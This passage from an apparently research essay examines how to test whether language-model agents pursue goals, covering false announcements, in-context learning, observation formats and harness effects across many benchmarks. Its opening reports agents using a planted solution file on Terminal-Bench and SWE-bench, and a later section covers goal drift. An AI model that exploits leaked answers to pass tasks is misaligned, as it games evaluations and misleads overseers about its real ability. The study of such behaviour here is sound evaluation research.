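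An agent can avoid something without writing down why, so these readings don't rule out restraint. A test with another file name makes that explanation less likely. When the researchers named the file `README.md`, the usual name for a project's documentation, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for `solution.sh`. If the agent had been avoiding `solution.sh` on principle, it would probably have used an ordinary README more often.

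The most plausible remaining explanation is that the agent sees the file name or command but doesn't connect it with the task. This fits the results of two interventions that increased use of the file without giving the agent a new goal. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the file from 11% to 37% of Terminal-Bench runs. Asking it at the moment of discovery whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised the figure to 53%.

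Tools and training mattered as well. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, giving GPT-OSS-120B a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line reduced its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the editor triggers habits from training, so the agent starts editing before it has looked around. The agent would then be imitating a usual way of working, which is one of the rival explanations to goal pursuit. In AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, and the same model fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks used it in 6.3%. This difference is small, and the model fine-tuned on AppWorld also solved more tasks without help, so it needed the solution less.

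To avoid the question of cheating, the tester could open a gap in a wall in a maze game, making the route to the exit much shorter, and see whether the agent takes it. Walking through a gap would not seem dishonest, so an agent that ignored it would have missed it or been following a habit.

### When the announcement is false

The one combination missing from AGNI's three conditions is an unchanged task with a prompt that says it has changed. In the tic-tac-toe position discussed earlier, X must take the top-middle square to stop O completing the top row. Suppose a tester tells the agent that completing a line now loses, but keeps the ordinary rules. An agent that acts on the announcement should take the bottom-left corner, and O will then complete the top row and win, whereas an agent that replays the familiar strategy will take the top-middle square and block O.

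The agent that ignores the announcement gets the better result here, so the tester has to look at the move rather than the score. If the same agent takes the top-middle square without the announcement and the corner with it, the announcement changed its choice, and recalling the ordinary strategy can't explain that change. The announcement doesn't name the corner, so the agent has to work out which move suits the new aim.

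In a longer game, an agent can find out by playing that a statement it has read is false. If it reads that the red key no longer works, it may look for another exit. If it finds none and wants to get out, it should try the key anyway. How soon it tries the key depends on its goal but also on how much it trusts what it reads.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) studied that trust, though not goals. Its benchmark includes grid worlds with notice boards and signposts, some accurate and some deliberately wrong. In one level, the effects of a chain of switches last once triggered. This level has one version with an accurate notice, one with no notice, and one with a false notice that a gate will close again. In another level, a signpost makes three false claims about a room that the model can also observe. Whenever the signpost conflicts with direct observation, the benchmark treats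 the observation as correct.

Liu and colleagues report that even strong models relied partly on the signpost instead of what they could observe. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.0% of the questions about the switches incorrectly with the accurate notice and 28.4% with no notice. So an accurate notice can make a model do worse, and a tester shouldn't assume that the announced version of a game is easier. But the comparison uses only two versions of a single grid-world level, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

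The same thing happened on a smaller scale in chess. Each model saw a diagram of the board and answered questions about the position. When the researchers added a line of standard chess notation that described the position with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and OpenAI o3's rose from 2.0% to 6.0%. Several weaker models made the same number of errors as before, or fewer.

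HalluWorld scores a model's answers to questions, even in a setting where the model also moves through the grid. A model that answers wrongly about the gate has a false belief, whatever its goal. The benchmark can serve as a control for a false-announcement test because it measures how readily a given model believes a notice that contradicts what it sees. The test of goals would then be whether the agent's moves make sense given that belief.

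### Reading a pass and a failure

The invented figures from the earlier examples show how announcing a change affects the evidence. Suppose a rule changes and an agent can discover the change during play. An agent that pursues the goal and knows about the change passes with probability 0.72. If nobody announces the change, and the agent works it out half the time and otherwise fails, that probability falls to 0.36. An agent that recalls the old strategy passes with probability 0.10 either way. An agent that follows its instructions step by step passes with probability 0.60 if the announcement tells it most of what to do, and 0.10 without an announcement.

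| Rival explanation | Change | A pass favours goal pursuit by | A failure favours the rival by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Announced | 7.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Recall | Unannounced | 3.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Step-by-step obedience | Announced | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Step-by-step obedience | Unannounced | 3.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

Telling the agent of the change makes both a pass and a failure more informative when the test is meant to distinguish goal pursuit from recall, because ignorance of the change can no longer explain a failure. But a pass then does little to rule out obedience, since the announcement gives an obedient agent much of the answer. This problem is smaller if the agent is told only that the red key no longer works and has to find another way out itself.

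A failure after an unannounced change is weak evidence in both comparisons. AGNI suggests that this problem occurs in practice, since the models regained most of what they had lost when they were told of the change. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.6% to 29.4%, but at least 59% of that fall disappeared once the prompt described the change. A tester who saw only the fall might conclude that the model had been repeating a routine.

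## Is adapting within an episode evidence of a goal?

When a language model discovers an unannounced change and finds another way to win, its recovery may come from an aim it had all along, from a pattern it picked up during the episode, or from both. An observer may well credit it with wanting to win in any of these cases. Unlike the Atari agents, whose play reflected only what they had learned in training, a language model can change its behaviour in response to earlier turns of the episode with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

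### Ten examples and a redundant question

In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking a user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

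Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's apparent goal as asking at least one question before it answers. That goal came from the examples, and a tester who tried only expressions with unknowns would not have noticed it.

They also describe a game-trained agent that adapted within each episode. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and in training a partner bot sometimes visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and usually got the order right at the first attempt. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it as penalties accumulated, even though it could observe its past rewards. The agent had been adapting to its partner's route rather than to the rewards.

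### Inferring a rule or repeating a move

Language models can sometimes work out a rule from the outcomes of their actions. In Zeng and Wang (2026), *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, people and models saw one of four nonsense words at a time and had to answer left or right. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. The correct answers to all four words sometimes swapped without notice. A player who has realised that they swap together can get the other words right after one error, while a player who has stored four separate answers must relearn each one.

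Zeng and Wang classed sessions as showing inference based on accuracy on the second trial after a swap, so a jump in accuracy on that trial was bound to appear in those sessions. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial, then rose to over 90% for people and about 80% for models on the second. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was lower for models than for people, and higher for larger models than for smaller ones.

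A model can also simply repeat itself. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, constructed histories for a game with ten buttons that give different rewards, repeating one button up to 100 times. Gemma2 2B, a small model from Google, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its reward was low. The 27B version did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stay with the best button it had tried instead of exploring the others. According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), a longer history gives an agent more feedback to learn from, but also more of its own earlier responses to imitate.

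### Do models learn from rewards in the prompt?

If the prompt lists past attempts with their rewards, a model might favour what was rewarded and avoid what wasn't, much as it would after training on those rewards. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can do it. They gave GPT-4.1 fifty attempts at puzzles in which four numbers must make 24, and showed it all its previous attempts and rewards each time. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the researchers kept the best. Performance dropped when they removed the rewards from the prompt or kept only the last three attempts.

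Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by altering the rewards. Their main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, tried each problem from two programming sets 50 times and each task in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, ten times. Its prompt showed up to ten earlier attempts with true rewards, flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts as the worst, random rewards, or no rewards.

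If the model was learning from the rewards, flipping them should have made it do no better than a model with no history, or even worse. But it did clearly better than a model with no history under all four conditions. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its performance on the programming problems, and random or missing rewards made no clear difference anywhere.

In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave six models a fixed set of five attempts at each programming problem. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem improved more over no history with true rewards than with either kind of false reward. Another 133 improved in a way that did not depend on true rewards, and 213 did not improve. This classification is crude because it counts a tie between true and false rewards as indifference to the reward, and ties are likely on problems that a model nearly always solves or fails.

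They also measured copying directly by generating 500 programs under each condition and counting those with the same structure as an earlier attempt. Showing the model ten attempts without their rewards raised the share of programs that matched any of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. The table shows how often the model copied the worst and the best attempt.

| What the prompt contained | Copied the worst attempt | Copied the best attempt |
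|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, except that this attempt's reward is flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Every reward set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The rewards changed copying in the expected direction, but moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect. Kwon and colleagues estimate that reward had about 14% as much influence as showing an attempt at all. That estimate is based on the probability of copying the worst attempt, but showing the best attempt raised copying of it by 0.7 percentage points, and showing its true reward added another 1.2.

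Differences in method could explain why the two groups' conclusions conflict. For their 90% figure, Song and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt so far had worked, whereas Kwon and colleagues averaged the scores of all attempts. Kwon and colleagues also didn't test any models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Even if Kwon and colleagues are right, their result is evidence against only one goal, maximising the number labelled as reward. A model trying to write a correct program can read the earlier attempts, judge them and disregard a false score.

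### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Recall is less of a problem in games that nobody has played before. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 newly written text games with hidden rules, some of which defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. As in AdaExploreBench, the agent has to discover the rules by acting. But here it plays each game for five episodes, or ten if the game is hard, and can use its experience from earlier episodes. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same.

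Li and colleagues ran eleven models in the same harness, three times per game, and scaled the scores so that 100 is a reference result, which in most games is the best possible one. The average score from the best episode of each run was 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of any agent, 81.8, in another harness.

Between 21 and 30 students played each game. Li and colleagues report a human advantage based on a score of 84.3, which counts only the best player of each game, picked afterwards, while the agents' scores are averages over three runs. The average for all participants was 43.6, lower than every agent's score except GPT-5 Mini's in the common harness.

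Comparing how people and agents play is more relevant to goals. In games that stayed the same, the actions in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for the three best people and 0.66 for agents based on Claude Opus 5, where 1 means identical. After a worse episode, the people reached a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that agents more often reuse a strategy that has worked, even if a better one exists, and the similarity scores fit this. The recovery rates are weaker evidence because they include only 39 human setbacks and because the people were chosen for high peak performance, which makes new personal bests more likely.

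An agent that reuses a strategy may still be pursuing a high score. In one run of GemForge, a game where players combine ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 saw a combination fail and wrote that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then repeated a plan worth 426 points, although 791 were possible. An agent that wanted the highest score but believed 426 was the limit would have done the same.

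Changing the game between episodes makes copying easier to spot. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. One GPT-5 Mini run served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its first five episodes, even though the king had rejected some dishes in that position. A Kimi K3 run compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested other qualities.

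### Equal scores, different first moves

A final score can hide the difference between these ways of playing. Suppose a player opens a red or a blue box in each of 100 rounds and earns a point for finding a prize. The prize is in the red box for the first 50 rounds and in the blue box for the last 50. After round 50, the tester announces that the prize is no longer in the red box.

Agent A switches to the blue box immediately after the change, but makes five careless mistakes before the change and five later on. Agent B makes no mistakes before the change, then opens the red box ten more times before switching to the blue one for the remaining 40 rounds. Both finish with 90 points.

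A program that changes boxes only after ten losses in a row would play exactly like B, but would not make A's first move after the announcement. Suppose an agent that pursues the prize would then open the blue box with probability 0.9, and an agent that repeats previously rewarded choices would open it with probability 0.1. A's first move then favours goal pursuit by 9 to 1. The total of 90 points is not evidence for either explanation if it is equally likely under both.

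B's slow recovery is harder to interpret. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people and macaques chose between two options, only one of which was rewarded, and the rewarded option switched periodically. People typically made one error after a switch before adjusting, while macaques took several trials. The macaques presumably still wanted the reward. B may likewise want the prize but learn slowly, or it may have missed the announcement.

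If nobody announces the change, an agent can get the first move right only by luck. The tester should then score the first move on which earlier feedback could have helped, as Zeng and Wang did with the trial after the first error. Swapping the labels between runs would also help. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models choosing between two equally good options, X and Y, almost always started with X. A similar preference for the word "blue" would make A look more perceptive than it is.

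### Changing the agent's history

Clearing an agent's history shows how much its improvement depends on that history. When Li and colleagues kept full records of earlier episodes in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points between the early and late episodes of a run. When they cleared the records after each episode, it lost 5.1 points. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with the records and 0.3 without them. These agents had evidently learned from their records, but even an agent with a lasting aim would forget the hidden rules if its records were cleared. To test for the aim separately, a tester could clear the history, state the rules in the prompt and check whether the agent still plays for the same outcome.

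Shuffling the history keeps the past actions but breaks the sequence that led to each result. Kwon and colleagues found that this did not hurt performance. On one set of programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with the original history and 0.243 with shuffled lines, but 0.122 with attempts at a different problem. In ScienceWorld, the averages were −42.2 with the original history and −38.6 with shuffled steps. Kwon and colleagues infer that the model picks out useful actions without relying on their order. The ScienceWorld result supports this poorly, because attempts at a different task gave −43.0, almost the same as the original history. If the original history wasn't helping, shuffling it could not have removed any benefit.

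A tester also needs to know how the agent would have behaved if nothing had changed. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which was reliable at a time, and continued each run from the same history both with and without a change in which group was reliable. When a group that had never been reliable became reliable, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed to use it in 57% of turns. It also failed to use the reliable group in 19% of turns when nothing had changed, so the change accounts for only about 38 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the failure rates were 13% with the change and 2% without it.

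GPT-5.5 usually called unreliable tools alongside the reliable ones, so it scored only 0.14 on Ye's measure of keeping to the reliable group. When Ye told it to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure, its score rose to 0.86. The instruction spells out the policy, so the model could have improved just by following it.

Another control is to reward a different outcome in the history from the one named in the prompt. Suppose the prompt tells an agent to reach the exit, but the record of earlier episodes awards points only for stepping on a blue square. The tester rearranges the grid so that the exit, the blue square and the recorded moves lie in different directions. An agent pursuing the prompt's goal will head for the exit, one that has taken its goal from the rewards will head for the blue square, and one that copies will repeat the old moves. Flipping the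 rewards of old attempts, as Kwon and colleagues did, cannot distinguish these three behaviors because it doesn't give the model another outcome to aim for.

### When learning supports goal pursuit

One can object that suspicion of in-context learning is misplaced, because learning flexibly to reach a fixed outcome is what goal pursuit looks like. In Shah and colleagues' account of the sphere game, the ideal agent follows the misleading partner at first, then notices the penalty and starts to explore for itself. An agent that never changed course after a failure would look much more like it was following a routine.

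The objection holds for agents that learn how to reach an outcome. It doesn't apply when the history also supplies the outcome, as Gopher's examples did. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by giving the same agent different histories and checking whether it still pursues the same outcome.

Two papers on goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from its original objective, come close to this test. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) replaced part of the agents' history with random strings, and the agents drifted further as the number of strings grew. Some of that drift may be a loss of ability, because an agent that starts to imitate random strings can no longer call its tools. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) avoids this problem by using the histories of weaker agents in a simulated stock market. Recent models largely kept to their goal when they worked from their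 own history, even under adversarial pressure, but often drifted when they continued from a weaker agent's. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently, so for the other models, keeping to the goal had depended partly on the history they were given.

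## Does the result depend on how the game is shown?

In the goal-drift experiments, researchers changed the history in the model's input but kept the task the same. A tester can likewise change only the observation format, which is how the harness presents the game state to the model. The harness can show a maze as text characters, a list of coordinates, a prose description or an image, and a model that solves the maze in one format may fail in another.

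### One grid in four formats

Suppose an agent (A) stands in the top-left corner of a 3×3 grid and has to reach a goal (G) in the top-right corner. With the symbols that Arghal and colleagues used, plus dots for open squares, the grid looks like this:

```
A # G
. # .
. . .
```

The only route is two squares down, two to the right and two up.

| Format | The same grid | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
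| Characters | As above | Finding the square to the left or right | Finding the square above or below, which is a whole row away in the text |
| Coordinates (column, row) | Agent (0,0), goal (2,0), walls (1,0) and (1,1) | Calculating where a move leads | Noticing that the walls form a barrier |
| Prose | "The goal is two squares to your right. A wall blocks the way and extends one square down." | Picking out what matters | Recovering exact positions |
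| Image | A drawing of nine squares, two of them dark | Keeping the layout in two dimensions | Counting rows and columns |

When a game gives positions as coordinates, models have to do arithmetic to work out where a move leads, and they can get this wrong. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models as World Models*, asked models up to the level of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to predict the result of single moves on a 5×5 grid. Errors were most common at the edges, and models sometimes changed the wrong coordinate. The largest models stopped misapplying the rule about edges once the prompt explained how each move changes the coordinates.

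A prose description of a game can omit information that other formats include. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a benchmark of 37 grid tasks that presents every game state in five formats: characters, prose, a structured list of objects, a picture and numerical arrays. In one example, an 11×11 grid with keys and locked doors, the character version includes every wall, but the prose doesn't mention the inner walls. The prose also places the goal 11 steps to the agent's right, when it is eight squares to the right and three down. A model that plays worse from this description may do so because it has less information.

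### When moving a wall changes the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, and a run of identical characters may form a single token. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models had to say which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. With a space after each dot, every dot formed its own token. Without spaces, as many as 32 dots could merge into one, and the models did better, probably because they had less to count.

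Merging is a problem for perturbation tests, however. If a tester places a wall in the middle of a row of dots, one token may become three, so the model receives different tokens for squares that have not changed. In a picture, the same wall changes only the pixels of one square. Other text formats have side effects too. Shifting a maze one column to the right changes half the numbers in a list of coordinates. Agentick's example prose lists objects from nearest to farthest, so a new starting position could reorder the whole description.

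One solution is to give every cell its own tokens. *AlphaMaze* (2025) uses a special token for each cell's coordinates, followed by one for its walls and one for its contents. Moving a wall then changes only the wall tokens of the cells next to it. But a model needs training before it can use such tokens. With an ordinary model, a tester can put spaces between the symbols and check how the text is split into tokens, although the experiment with the dots suggests that the spaces could make the grid harder to read.

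### Images against characters

In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 17 tasks presented as images, and also presented four of the tasks as text characters. The four were a maze, a sliding-block puzzle, a puzzle about fitting pieces together, and an incorrect equation that the agent must fix by moving matchsticks. GPT-5 did better with characters on most of these tasks, often succeeding at three to four times its rate with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with characters on one task, worse on another and about the same on the other two. Two open-weight models struggled in both formats.

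On the matchstick task, by contrast, all four models did substantially better with images. In the character version, each large symbol was made of many small characters, and the researchers suspect that the irregular shapes and spacing made the symbols hard to recognise. So even for a model that usually does better with characters, images are sometimes easier to read.

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of format more carefully. The models played a maze game and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Both formats gave the same information about the same boards, and the prompts differed only in the sentence describing the format. The table shows success rates when the model made up to three moves before receiving the updated board.

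| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 84.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8% | 32.4% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.4% | 0.4% | 32.0% | 14.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.4% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 65.8% |

The format made little difference to the two strongest models, so GPT-5's difficulty with images may not apply to its successors. But how an image is drawn can still matter. When the maze boards had flat colours and no grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the correct coordinates of a marked cell 43.3% of the time. Adding row and column numbers raised this to 88.8%.

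### Characters against other kinds of text

Agentick's scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for a strong reference program. When it reasoned briefly before each move, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the game shown as text characters and 0.181 with it described in prose. Since the prose can omit walls, the difference of 0.047 may reflect missing information as well as format. Berseth reports that characters beat prose consistently across the four Qwen models, the only ones tested in both formats. No model that accepts images has been tested on the pictures.

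*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between two text formats. It presented mazes either as a character grid or as a list of connected cells, with 50 mazes of each size. On 5×5 mazes, with instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86% with the list and 34% with the grid. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78% and 26%, and DeepSeek-Chat 74% and 30%, but GPT-5 mini scored about the same with both, at 30% and 32%. Without the instruction to reason, Gemini scored higher with the grid (34%) than with the list (8%).

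These figures need some caution because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference path exactly, even though a maze could have several valid routes. Four different models also scored oddly close together with the grid, all between 26% and 34%, so something about how the grids were drawn or scored may have held them all back.

### When misreading looks like a missing goal

Even so, changing the format can affect success as much as a perturbation does. Gemini 2.5 Flash's difference of 52 points is slightly larger than the biggest loss that Singh and colleagues measured after an unannounced change, though the tasks were very different. If a perturbation makes the game state harder to read, success can fall without any change in what the agent pursues. Larger boards, for example, can be harder to read. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly located 40.4% of marked cells in images of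 6×6 boards but 8.8% in images of 12×12 boards.

Misreading can also make an agent look indifferent to its goal. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to plan a whole Sokoban level at once from an image, it pushed no boxes in 38% of levels. With text, its most common failure was to push a box into a position that made the level unsolvable. The text results show that the model tries to move the boxes when it can read the board, though an observer who had only the image results might conclude that it wasn't trying.

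In VisGym, Wang and colleagues gave models an image of the finished puzzle at the start, which should have made the task easier. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead did worse on the matchstick task and on a task of ordering zoomed-in views. They often stopped before they had finished, which could look like giving up. But when Gemini was asked whether the starting image and the goal image looked exactly the same, it wrongly answered yes for 80% of pairs from the zoomed-in task and 57% from the matchstick task. It may therefore have stopped because it mistook the unsolved puzzle for a solved one.

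### Testing whether the agent can read the state

The first control is to ask the agent questions about the game state, separately from having it play. Zhang and colleagues asked their models to name the object in a marked cell, give the cell's coordinates, predict the result of one move and track the player's position over a series of moves. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the right coordinates for 83.3% of cells when the game was shown as text and 23.3% when it was shown as an image. When the images had row and column numbers, it got 75.4% of coordinates right, and its success rate at Sokoban rose from 5.8% to 18.7%.

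They also trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about what the board contained. They left the language part unchanged and included no solutions to levels in the training. Sokoban success with images rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. On the maze game, which was not part of the training, the share of mazes solved in a single response rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. This is strong evidence that many of the earlier failures came from misreading the image, because the training could not have given the language part a new goal.

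The questions should cover what the agent needs to know to choose its move. Three other models correctly predicted the result of a single move in only 22% to 30% of cases, even when the board was in text. They scored between 89% and 98% when the researchers removed the board and told them what was in the two cells ahead of the player, so they knew the rule but couldn't apply it to the board.

A good move doesn't prove that the agent read the state correctly. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) checked 30 moves that Llama3-70b suggested from character grids. The model read the grid correctly in 76% of cases and reasoned soundly in 84% of those, so it did both in about 64%. Yet 73% of the moves were optimal, so roughly three of the 30 were optimal despite a misreading or faulty reasoning.

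These questions should go to a separate copy of the agent, because asking the playing agent about a wall could draw its attention to the wall.

### Crossing format with perturbation

The second control is to run the original and the changed game in at least two formats. Here is an invented example in which an agent plays 100 games under each condition:

| Format | Original layout | Changed layout | Drop |
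|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Image | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A tester who used only images would see success fall by 40 points and might conclude that the agent had been repeating a routine. But the same change costs only 10 points with characters. The useful figure is the interaction, the difference between the two drops:

$$I=(70-30)-(90-80)=30\ \text{points}$$

So 30 of the 40 points depend on the format. If the agent also answers questions less accurately about the changed images than about the originals, misreading is the likely cause. If it reads both equally well, the drop may come from recall tied to one format. For example, an agent might have memorised solutions to familiar images but have to work out its moves when the game is shown as text characters.

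If success had fallen by 40 points in both formats, the interaction would be zero, and a problem specific to reading images would be unlikely to explain the drop. The tester would still have to find out whether the agent had lost a skill or was pursuing a different goal.

Measuring an interaction takes more games than measuring a single drop, because the interaction combines the uncertainty of four success rates. With 100 games per cell, the interaction in the example has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 25 games per cell, the margin would be about 32 points, so a true interaction of 30 points could easily go unnoticed.

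The game also has to be easy enough that a perturbation can noticeably lower the agent's success rate. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 1.3% of Sokoban levels from images when it had to give the whole plan at once, so no perturbation could have lowered its success by more than 1.3 points. Its poor planning also hid its difficulty with images. Its success rate was 7.6 points higher with text than with images in that setting, and 37.7 points higher in the maze game with regular updates, where planning was easier. A tester should therefore choose levels that the agent sometimes wins and sometimes loses with both text and images.

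### Should a robust goal survive a change of format?

One objection is that these controls are too lenient. An agent with a robust goal should pursue it in any format it can read, just as a person who wants to leave a building can use either a floor plan or written directions. If the agent reads two formats equally well but heads for the exit in only one, its behaviour depends on something that doesn't affect the outcome, which would be a good reason to doubt that it pursues the exit robustly.

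The reply is sound, but it is hard to establish that an agent can read a format well enough, because naming the contents of one cell is easier than combining all the cells into a map and planning a route. Li and colleagues argue that their maze results are evidence against the agents having a robust internal model of space. But an agent that lacks the capability to form such a model could still be trying to reach the exit.

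In their experiment, models that had not been told to reason most often failed by heading straight towards the target and ignoring the walls. This behaviour is equally consistent with an agent that pursues the target but has not registered the walls and with one that only steps towards the target without planning.

Success in several formats is more informative than failure in one. An agent that reaches the exit whether the game is shown as characters, coordinates or images is unlikely to be replaying moves it associates with one arrangement of text. But its success is weaker evidence against attraction to a familiar cue, because the letter G, the word "goal" and a picture of a flag may all attract the agent to the same square.

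## Does the result belong to the model or to its harness?

Besides determining the observation format, a harness may remind the model of its goal, keep notes, work out routes, allow retries after failures and reject illegal moves. Any of these can make an agent seem more persistent, or better at planning, than the model would be without it.

### What each part can create or hide

Suppose an agent has to reach the exit of a maze, and a tester blocks the corridor it usually takes. If the harness repeats "reach the exit" at every step, the agent will probably keep looking for the exit through a long detour, even if the model would have lost track of the goal without the reminder. The test would then miss the model's goal drift. Many harnesses repeat the goal by default because they send the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, with every request.

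Stored notes can cause failures as well as successes. A note that the exit is at the end of the left corridor helps an agent recover after being moved to a new starting square. If the tester blocks that corridor, the same note leads the agent into a wall. The model may be relying on an outdated record, even though the failure looks like recall of a known solution.

A path-finder takes a destination and returns a route, so an agent that has one will get around the new wall whether or not the model can plan. If the model chooses the destination, a path-finder may improve a test of what the agent pursues, rather than how well it does so, because bad navigation can no longer obscure the model's goal.

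Retries inflate success rates. On one set of Potapov's 3×3 mazes, random moves succeeded in 24.3% of attempts. If a harness allowed five attempts per maze and counted the best, and all the mazes were equally hard, random moves would succeed in about 75% of mazes (1 − (1 − 0.243)⁵).

Filtering out illegal moves is most misleading when the tester has changed a rule. If the filter rejects moves that follow the old rule until the model happens to offer a valid one, the agent will seem to have learned the new rule. In the chess experiment by Pleiss and colleagues, a filter would have hidden GPT-4o's many illegal moves. Listing the legal moves in advance is even more misleading, because it in effect reveals the change to the model.

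### A game without instructions

The clearest evidence of how much a harness matters comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes a benchmark of small turn-based games. The foundation's own studio designed the games to be unlike existing ones and left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so an agent's success is less likely to come from recall or attraction to familiar cues. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five input keys, undo a move or select a cell.

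The system prompt tells the agent that it is playing a game and that its "goal is to win". It explains how to reply, but the agent has to play to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic interaction. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter.

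An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. If people typically finish a level in $h$ actions and a slower agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do therefore gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the Foundation stops an agent after five times the human median. Later levels count for more than early ones. So a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent won 60% of its games. An agent that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again loses a lot of credit, even if it eventually wins.

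ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently agents learn new games. The Foundation did not design it to detect goals, and nobody perturbs a game during the test. It is still useful here because researchers have run the same model on the same games in different harnesses.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When the Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Both scores are for the semi-private set, 55 games that the Foundation reserves for testing commercial models.

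The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
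|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the bottom row, where effort was set to "none", the score still rose by 61.5 points, although there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep. Much of the gain may therefore come from compaction, or a fuller record of what had happened in the game, rather than from keeping the hidden reasoning. ARC Prize changed compaction and the retention of reasoning together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

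The scores also don't show that Astra tried harder to win in one harness than in the other. The prompt gives only the general goal of winning, so the agent has to infer the specific goal, such as making two shapes match. If the harness then discards that reasoning, the agent may lose both the specific goal and its knowledge of the controls, unless it wrote them down. A drop in score could reflect either loss. Reading the agent's notes from just before it goes off course would help show which one occurred.

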